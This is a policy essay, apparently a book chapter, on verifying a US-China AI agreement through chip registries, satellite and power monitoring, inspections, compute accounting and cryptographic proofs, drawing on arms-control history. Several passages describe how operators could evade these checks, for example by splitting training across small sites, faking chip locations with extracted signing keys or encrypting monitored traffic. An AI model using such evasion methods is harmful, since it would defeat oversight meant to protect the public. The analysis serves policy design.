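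Good inspection methods could not save an arms-control treaty between Washington and Moscow once one side no longer wanted it. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By October, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, they had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement. Moscow says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and got no answer, according to *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* on the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet. Kommersant explains that Washington does not want to restrict itself while China builds up its nuclear forces.

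### Declarations

Under New START, each side regularly gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, with the location and unique number of each. An inspector could then compare the number on a missile with the number on the list. Each side also notified the other when it moved a missile or bomber, and the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 such notices.

A state's declaration of its weapons can be incomplete. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. International investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

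Baker and colleagues want organisations to declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Ownership is less sensitive than use, and the researchers point out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip.

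A rival could check such a registry against outside estimates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. If China declared only half a million chips, the United States would have reason to ask about the other 620,000.

### National technical means

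Treaties call a state's own tools for monitoring another state, mainly satellites, "national technical means". SALT I and later New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Satellites are best at monitoring objects that are large, hard to move and unlike their surroundings, such as missile silos.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliably detecting a data centre at about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips need. A site of that size has cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of rooftop cooling equipment found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

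They rely on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But it tested sites that nobody was trying to hide. They think a data centre that a government deliberately hid might escape notice even if it held 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

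Electricity records offer another check, because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, though so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to work through, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The power company would also have to share its records, and a Chinese company would be very unlikely to do so without Beijing's permission.

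A developer could also spread its work over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Each group would use about 5 megawatts, half the amount that makes a site easy to find.

### On-site and challenge inspections

Satellites cannot show what happens inside a building. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors made short-notice visits to missile bases and named the site only after landing in the country. The host then had nine hours to take them there, which left little time to hide a 16-metre missile. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In some of these, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to conceal their design. The pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and they never resumed.

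The Chemical Weapons Convention formally grants broader inspection rights. A member can demand a challenge inspection of any suspected site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. However, the host can take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors in, and it may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

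Inspection is the arms-control method closest to being ready for AI. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Detecting deception by a government that has prepared for an inspection is harder than visiting a data centre. The paper describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed the scale did not think that level was feasible yet.

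The value of a visit depends on what the host might be hiding. Moving 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment would take far longer than the 108 hours before inspectors get in, but an operator could erase a model's weights long before then. Properly erasing a disk leaves no residue, unlike nuclear work, which is harder to clean up. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of enriched uranium in a workshop that Iran had just refurbished.

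Inspectors can also catch a large diversion by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the registry, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has moved only 16 H100s, which have enough memory for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples, the same 300 checks have about a 0.5% chance of revealing it. Inspectors would have to check about 170,000 chips to reach 95%.

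### Seals and continuous monitoring

Inspectors can leave equipment to monitor a site between visits. The IAEA seals containers of nuclear material and installs cameras in storage halls. A broken seal or a gap in the recording gives the agency a reason to measure everything again, though it does not prove that anyone took material.

Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors stayed at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left the factory. The factory could still build the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans used an X-ray machine to tell the two apart. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a factory in Utah.

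Cameras in a data centre could show whether anyone removes chips or tampers with monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues also suggest visits during construction to look for hidden rooms, a practice they take from the IAEA. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection as relatively established, and intrusive mainly during setup. The paper recommends trying out such methods on exported chips first, so that they would already work if governments later wanted them for an AI agreement. That seems sensible, although China might associate the methods with American export controls if they were first used to enforce those controls.

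The connection between a data centre and the internet is the nearest equivalent to a factory gate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of everything that passes through this connection, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could then compare the record with the operator's account of what the machines had done. They would need a separate test to determine whether the work was permitted.

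Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could ignore anything too small to hold a missile stage. Inspectors can't use size to decide which data to ignore, and a stream of AI answers helping a criminal looks from outside like one helping a bank.

### Material accounting

Nuclear-style accounting cannot reveal a secret copy of a model's weights, but it works much better for chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make.

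According to Belfield, each nuclear-related good under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and, every year, check a sample of the chips that owners have not yet destroyed.

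Belfield would let only countries with approved AI regulation import the best chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. China's slow orders for the H200 suggest that this reward is losing its value. Because China's own chip industry is growing, inspectors would also need to visit Chinese factories, where they would learn about a technology whose progress there the United States is trying to slow.

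A trusted server could limit where some chips might be by timing their signed replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't send one faster than light allows. Scher and Thiergart explain that the weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates the method as novel but not invasive.

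Baker and colleagues extend accounting from chips to the work they do. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the declared jobs add up to 14 million and the chips were busy throughout, inspectors would ask what the other 7.6 million were used for. Their measurements would have a margin of error, however, and 5% would equal the work of 500 chips, enough to run about 30 copies of a model that needs 16.

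Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a job that takes 80,000 chips now would take 10,000 in three years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. Better chips would shrink the sites further.

### Informants

Human sources have revealed some of the most important arms-control violations. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile disclosed the enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

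One proposal is for programmes in which employees would see some of their employer's confidential declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person. An employee who knew that a declaration was false could tell the inspectors without going to the press. The programmes could also offer anonymity or money. Inspectors would interview staff about a narrow list of subjects and look for contradictions. Spying could gather the same information without the other government's consent, although third countries would have trouble judging the evidence.

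All three methods have precedents, and they can reveal false declarations, hidden data centres or tampering with equipment. Developing a frontier model involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Even hiding a data centre in an unusual place involves outsiders. Few companies know how to build one under water, for example, so a government that ordered one would have to trust the staff of one of those companies to keep it secret.

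A government can reduce the risk that employees expose secret AI work by using a small, loyal and closely watched team, or by preparing employees for their interviews. Fewer people may also know about the work as AI systems take over more of it.

### Joint commissions

Inspections and satellite images often show something that neither side can immediately explain. After SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where their officials met in private. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained there that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States made the shelters smaller. The INF Treaty and New START created similar bodies.

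A commission helps when both governments want to clear up a doubt. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The INF Treaty's commission also failed to settle an American complaint about a new Russian missile, and the United States eventually left that treaty over the issue.

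The United States and China have no such body for AI, though officials could use their new dialogue for this purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest that when evidence is unclear, a party could ask for an explanation, investigate one site, demand more intrusive checks for a limited time, ask the other side to pause a group of machines or, finally, impose a partial penalty. They would also expect a cloud company or its government to report violations on the company's machines, so failing to report one would count against them.

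A commission on AI models would have much less time to act. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was years from completion when the Americans saw it, whereas a stolen model could be in use within hours.

| Method | Treaty use | AI counterpart | What it could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | New START's lists of numbered missiles | Registry of chips and data centres | Whether declared chips match outside estimates |
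| National technical means | Satellites under SALT I and New START | Satellite images, power records | Whether large data centres exist |
| On-site and challenge inspection | INF visits; a right under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Data centre visits | Number and location of declared chips |
| Seals and continuous monitoring | IAEA seals and cameras; INF factory gates | Cameras, recorders on cables | Whether chips stay in place and roughly what they do |
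| Material accounting | IAEA nuclear safeguards | Tracking chips and chip-hours | Whether large amounts of computing are missing |
| Informants | Reports to the IAEA | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Violations that many people know about |
| Joint commission | SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START | None yet | Nothing by itself, but it can explain doubtful evidence |

### Checking what the chips are doing

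Finding a data centre does not show what its owner uses it for. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the same machines did anything else, and whether the country has undeclared machines. A government that wants to cheat will look for the question its rival is least able to answer. If the rival would catch 95% of false reports but only 30% of hidden data centres, the government would hide a data centre.

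Whistleblowers, interviews and spying can help with all four questions. Baker and colleagues add three technical layers, one of which uses security features inside the chips. A chip that starts only with approved software could sign a record of every model it trained or ran, and inspectors could check that the records were complete. This layer would give the most precise evidence of any. Early versions exist, but the owner can attack the chip physically, and the company that designed it might have left a weakness on purpose. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in such features on its own chips and those of its rival AMD. Flaws in a chip's hardware are usually permanent, so fixing one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

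Another layer of verification would be recording devices on the cables between chips. The devices would save a random sample of the data passing through, and inspectors would check the sample against the declared work. Companies could fit some versions to existing machines, but recording all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign parts close to the chips. Researchers have not yet worked out how to prove from the traffic that the machines did only the declared work. An operator could also defeat the devices by encrypting the data and withholding the key.

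The last technical layer would use sensors to measure power, heat and electromagnetic signals and estimate how hard the chips were working. Inspectors would also rerun short, randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers they trusted. Different results would probably mean the declaration was false, while matching results with too much power use would probably mean the chips had also done undeclared work. An operator might still avoid detection by inventing a convincing record of training that never happened, or by keeping undeclared work within the margin of error. The sensors could be simple, but covering every chip would take millions of them.

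Scher and Thiergart group their mechanisms by three aims. Inspections and location signals are meant to find the chips. Tests inside the protected part of the chip described earlier are meant to show that the right model was tested. To show that known chips are not training a large model, they suggest reruns, power measurements and secure processors attached to the chips, which they thought developers could design and test in less than two years. Most of their other mechanisms would take years of research.

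They also see promise in limiting how fast data can pass between groups of chips. Suppose 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a 1-gigabit-per-second line to the outside. To train a trillion-parameter model with other groups, they might have to send 2 terabytes after every step, which would take about 4.4 hours. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take about five years. But the same line could carry answers for hundreds of thousands of users. A developer could partly get around the limit by compressing the data or exchanging it less often, and researchers are getting better at both. The limit also wouldn't stop thieves, who could send out the weights over the same line in 2.2 hours, as in the earlier example.

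Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they pay more attention to monitoring known data centres than to finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous models need fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that monitoring would miss small secret data centres but argues that monitoring would still keep forbidden methods off the largest machines. For some years, that could be enough to enforce a rule on the most powerful new models.

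### Large training runs and small copies

The protocol that Bessent described would instead require knowing whether a criminal has obtained a copy of the weights, who is using a hosted model, and what they are using it for. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for large-scale work, but admit that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a smaller scale.

A gang that ran one copy of an AI model on 16 H100s would use roughly 16 kilowatts, about as much as two electric cars charging at home. Satellite detection becomes reliable at about 600 times that power. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million AI chips worldwide have owners nobody can identify. If those were all H100s, they could run more than 60,000 copies.

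Two of Baker's technical layers might eventually help with small copies. If a developer encrypted its weights for approved chips, as the SL5 draft proposes, the chips' security features or the devices on the cables could record each use. But these methods are among the least developed, and they would not help with a model that someone had already published or copied without encryption.

Inspectors could also monitor what users ask AI models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses running classifiers over every request and answer on monitored machines to look for forbidden research. The same technique could look for people writing ransomware. Anthropic and OpenAI already screen their own customers' use in a similar way, but few governments would let a rival's software read everything their citizens and companies ask. The classifiers would also miss gangs that run models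 on their own unmonitored servers.

Monitoring chips could still support a protocol on nonstate actors indirectly. A rule on guarding weights must define which models it covers, and a rival would want to know that no one had secretly trained another. Training a frontier model takes so many chips for so long that inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing a secret run. Each government could then be reasonably confident that it knew which companies in the other country had the most dangerous models. It would still need audits and tests of hosted models to judge whether those companies kept criminals out.

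Early knowledge of training would also give defenders more time. Baker and colleagues see the purpose of verification as ensuring that governments understand the newest models and use them for defence before others catch up. They do not expect it to permanently stop any ability from spreading. Early warning would be most useful if a Chinese developer planned to publish the model it was training.

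### Why some technologies resist control

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that governments have been able to limit some weapons and not others because technologies differ in how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and in how widely armies and economies use them. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to see more, and if the technology is also widely used, they will learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

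| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles since the 1970s | Warships |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear material | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites |

In a study of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, long-range missiles were among the easiest to limit. Warships belong to an industry full of other secrets, but states could recognise them without inspectors. Nuclear plants require close inspection because they can make fuel for either reactors or bombs, and states have accepted this because an inspector learns little there about the rest of the army or economy. Almost every attempt at control has failed where a technology requires close inspection and the inspection would expose many other secrets, a combination the study calls a "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators repeatedly discussed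 banning anti-satellite weapons, for example, but a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one.

Their account adds another explanation for the success of SALT I, which is that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for both missiles and space flights. By the early 1970s, its missiles stood in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. Over the same years, satellites improved and the two countries approached parity.

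Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because a military system's purpose is hidden in its code and the technology is spreading through both armies and economies. Their argument is strong against a treaty limiting military AI, but weaker against a protocol on nonstate actors, which would not require either government to give up any military use. The protocol would still have a similar problem with users, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask a model for exactly the same thing. Chips are easier to monitor than models, because an inspector can recognise a large AI data centre, even if it is hard to tell whether an army or a business is using it.

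They suggest that in such cases governments should make rules about conduct, because outsiders can see its effects. A rule against publishing certain model weights fits this advice, as does a duty to act against a gang after receiving evidence. They acknowledge the drawback that a government finds out about a violation only after the damage is done.

### A treaty without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspectors to check compliance. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The United States had already decided in 1969 to give up its own biological weapons, so it lost little by signing.

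The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place under cover of civilian biotechnology. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the programme's size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

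Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe's argument accounts for both problems. Cheating is hard to detect because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and inspections could expose many secrets because many companies own that equipment.

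The convention has been of some use. Hardly any government now openly claims a right to such weapons. The convention probably restrained states that had little interest in them, but not the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons and expected to keep them secret.

An unverified protocol on AI models would probably work in the same uneven way. Neither the United States nor China wants an independent gang to attack its hospitals, and each would have reasons to keep that part of the bargain even if the other could not check. A government would be tempted to cheat when it found a gang useful, or when its companies stood to lose a lot of business by not publishing their weights. A rival would soon notice a forbidden publication, but it might need a defector like Pasechnik to learn that a government had secretly given a model to a gang.

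## How rivals can inspect and share safety knowledge without giving away capability

Stricter inspections might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme years before Pasechnik defected, but they would also have taken foreign experts through the laboratories of members that were obeying the rules. A government that opens its sites to prove its honesty also reveals information that would help a rival in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason arms control is rare.

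### How much inspection an agreement can bear

In one model of such agreements, inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but so little else that the inspecting side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. The first requirement sets a minimum level of inspection and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible.

The level of inspection, τ, is the chance that inspectors detect a secret effort to arm in a given period. Let λ be the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, G the value of success, k the cost of trying, and S the reward for keeping the agreement, which a cheater loses on being found out. The model assumes that a successful effort becomes obvious at once. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state will not cheat if

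[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose that λ is 10%, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10. Cheating would then yield a gain of 4, and inspectors would need at least a 33% chance of detecting it. Suppose also that each 10 percentage points of detection let the inspecting side gain 1 by exploiting what it sees, and that it would break the agreement if it could gain more than 5 this way. The maximum is then 50%, so any detection level between 33% and 50% would work. If the sites held more secrets and each 10 points were worth 2, the maximum would fall to 25% and no level would work. Faster cheating could also rule out every level, because raising λ to 15% would raise the minimum to 59%, above the original 50% maximum.

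If inspection revealed only whether a side was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, even if the temptation to cheat were strong. The inspected side could open everything to its rival, which would learn of any violation at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. On this reasoning, the lack of trust that David Sacks complains of would then not matter.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. His suspicion had some basis, since American officials told reporters in January 1999 that spies had worked undercover on the United Nations inspection teams. The Americans had learned of some earlier weapons work only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, so they were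 not reassured when inspectors found no evidence. Their remaining doubts contributed to the invasion of 2003.

The trade-off is worse for some activities than for others. Verifying a ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly. Verifying a ban on turning the material into weapons could require searches of many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Training a frontier model is more like producing the material, and handing a copy of the weights to a gang is more like making the weapon. The handover may also stay secret after it succeeds. The theoretical model of the trade-off does not allow for this, so inspectors would need a better chance of catching the handover than that model suggests.

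The trade-off does not explain the timing of agreements. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can prompt rivals to agree. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that expected to be deceived choose intensive verification.

### Why equal inspections would not be an equal exchange

In Coe and Vaynman's main model, one side might arm and the other inspects, but they show in an appendix that the results hold when both might arm. The United States and China would presumably each insist on inspecting the other, and the same kind of visit would expose them to different losses.

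The United States would worry most about revealing its methods. A Chinese inspector who saw how an American laboratory prepares data or divides a training run among its chips might learn something that saves China months of research. That would shrink the American lead, which, if Bessent is right, is the reason the two governments are talking.

American inspectors in China would probably learn fewer new methods than Chinese inspectors in the United States. But they could learn how many of China's chips are working, how well its domestically made chips perform and which foreign parts it still needs, and Washington could use this to target its export controls better. They would also see the power lines, cooling plants and cables that a saboteur would attack. American data centres have the same weak points, but losing a site does more harm to a country with less computing power. If one country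 has five large sites and the other has fifty of the same size, losing one site removes 20% of the first country's capacity and 2% of the second's.

Inspection is riskier still for a state with a closed political system. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where a free press reports on most things and civilian firms own the inspected sites with one where the government hides much of its business and the army runs the sites. Inspectors would discover far more in the second. China is closer to the second type, though its AI companies are mostly private. American laboratories guard their methods closely and do some government work, so the United States doesn't fit the first type exactly.

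Equal numbers of visits would therefore not make the exchange equal. China might accept tests of its models more readily than visits to its data centres, because its companies publish most of their models. The United States might prefer to let inspectors count chips, which reveals little about methods. But the United States would most want to count Chinese chips, and China would most want to know what unreleased American models can do. The exchange should become more even as the gap closes, because Chinese laboratories will have more methods worth taking.

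### Information barriers

One remedy is to have a machine inspect the secret and report only whether it meets the agreed limit. A radiation detector can tell whether a container holds a nuclear warhead, but its full readings would reveal a good deal about the design. An information barrier sends the readings to a computer, which compares them with agreed values and shows only a green or red light. American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together, but no arms treaty has put them into routine use.

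Each side has reason to distrust a device built by the other. The inspected side could build one that lights the green lamp whatever is in the container, and the inspectors could build one that records the secret readings. Instead, the two sides can design the device together from simple parts, and the inspected side can then supply ten copies. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If one copy is rigged, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it rather than dismantle it. If more than one is rigged, they will dismantle at least one. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged device, which is much harder with a modern processor than with a simple circuit.

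The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, dealt with the same problem more simply. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how treaty members may use only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before takeoff or supply its own for the flight.

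A sealed computer could load an AI model, run an agreed test and report only whether the model had passed. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers have built early versions that keep the test questions private. A version that rivals could use would also have to protect the model from the testers. The two sides would have to fix the questions in advance, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal much more than one. An inspector who could ask ten questions about a model's size, choosing each based on the previous answer, could place it in one of 1,024 ranges.

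### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a challenge inspection can negotiate what inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access. It can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must try to satisfy them in some other way about anything it has hidden.

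Data centre operators could use these methods now by covering screens and cable labels, keeping inspectors away from staff who are not involved, and letting inspectors pick racks of chips at random to count. Managed access suits chips better than models, because almost everything secret about a model is inside the computer, and logging off hides what the inspectors came to check. Managed access requires no special device, but inspectors have to trust that the covers hide only what the host says they do, and a host that covers too much will look as if it is hiding a violation.

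### Neutral evaluators

An organisation from a third country could examine both sides' models and tell each only whether the other had complied. This needs no new technology. Government institutes and private firms already test models before release, though under voluntary arrangements with developers. None has authority to test unreleased models from both the United States and China.

A neutral evaluator is hard to find. Britain's AI Security Institute has the skill, but Britain is an American ally. A country acceptable to both sides might have to hire its experts from one of them, which would create a risk of spying, as the Iraqi inspections showed. Under nuclear safeguards, a state can refuse individual inspectors, which helps against known spies. An evaluator that held copies of the best American and Chinese models would also attract thieves. Testing each model on its developer's machines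 would avoid this, but the developer could substitute a different model unless the evaluator had a way to identify the one being tested.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Hardware that both sides trust can provide that identification. The security features and monitoring devices described earlier could do so without revealing the weights, but each country would suspect a hidden weakness in chips designed by the other's companies.

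Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs of the security parts so that anyone can examine them, then scanning finished chips to check that they match the designs, though no one yet has a complete method for doing so. They also propose analysing sensitive records on small "trusted clusters", groups of computers that both sides could physically guard. They think people could still get round the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

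A cryptographic proof would reduce the need to trust the machine. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer would first give the inspector a fingerprint of its weights, as in the earlier section, then run the agreed test and produce a proof that the answers came from the model with that fingerprint. The inspector could check the proof on an ordinary computer and learn nothing about the weights beyond what the answers revealed.

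The obstacle is the amount of computation. By 2024, researchers could produce a proof for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At one proof per answer, a test with 300 answers would take about 75 hours. The same test on a trillion-parameter model would take around 240 days on the same equipment if proof time rose in proportion to model size. More machines and better methods would shorten this, but the proof would still not reveal an undeclared model.

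### Which research rivals can share

Inspectors check whether a rival has kept a rule, but governments may also want to help each other make models safer. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in doing so. Joint safety research may advance AI capabilities everywhere, or it may help a rival more than one's own country. It may expose other national secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid. It may also give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in software the two have developed together.

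They rate each risk for four areas of work: verification (research on how to check claims about AI systems), protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared software and computing power), and evaluations (methods for testing models).

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
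| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Working together on protocols carries the least risk of giving away capability, because protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research is nearly as safe because it concerns ways of confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, which need not make any model better. Its main dangers are that designing a device may require revealing details of secret hardware, and that one side may build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people who find flaws in them. Working together also gives each side more reason to trust the result than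 if the other had built it alone.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because the same computers and software can train a dangerous model. Sharing evaluations is also riskier, because a good tester has to bring out everything a model can do. Asking models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A tester who shares a technique like this may also be showing a rival how to improve its models.

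The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment and did not aim to compare the benefits of the four areas or advise against the riskier ones. The rating for verification covers only developing the methods, and using them inside a rival's data centre could reveal much more. Protocols also have a political weakness, because governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

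### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and some members of Congress who visited were alarmed at how lightly Americans guarded them. Engineers had developed a coded lock, later called a permissive action link, that stops anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by higher authority. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described them in a public speech in Michigan.

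The United States wanted the Soviet Union to know how to lock its nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it shared basic lock designs with the Soviet Union, and could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is hard to say how much the American disclosures contributed.

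The United States refused China similar help. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982. His hosts asked for help with the locks, and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials turned it down, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal reason also seems weak, because the treaty's ban on helping others make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought China might already have obtained such help from Russia.

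RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that the United States may want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit, but must avoid advancing their AI. It suggests that talks on risk-management procedures or incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation. Safety is also harder to separate from capability in an AI model than in a bomb. A lock on a bomb does not make the explosion larger, but training a model on human feedback, a common safety technique, also makes the model more useful. Methods for guarding a model's weights are closer to the lock, because sharing them need not make a rival's model more capable.

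### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchanges with China's nuclear laboratories, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. The exchanges grew out of visits by physicists that began in the 1970s. Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist who had befriended an American while both worked in Copenhagen, arranged many of the later contacts.

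Both governments learned things from these visits. In 1990 China admitted five Americans to its test site, although it knew that only two were weapons scientists. The other three worked with American foreign intelligence. When Chinese weapons specialists came to the United States in February 1994 and asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the Energy Department refused.

Hecker first went to China the next month. American laboratories were already helping Russia protect its nuclear material through work related to Cooperative Threat Reduction, and he wanted to know whether China had similar problems. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found safety and security practices lax or absent. The State Department approved exchanges that July, and in October he took four colleagues to the headquarters of China's weapons laboratory in Mianyang. His hosts were candid on many subjects, but he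 learned only later that China had tested a nuclear device that week.

Hecker wanted to begin with basic science and build enough trust to discuss the safety of the weapons themselves. Washington feared espionage and worried about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. It confined the exchanges to preventing the spread of weapons and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw them. The Americans lost much of their close contact with Chinese weapons scientists, but workshops on the permitted subjects began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at the Beijing institute showing Chinese officials and nuclear companies how to combine equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material in one system.

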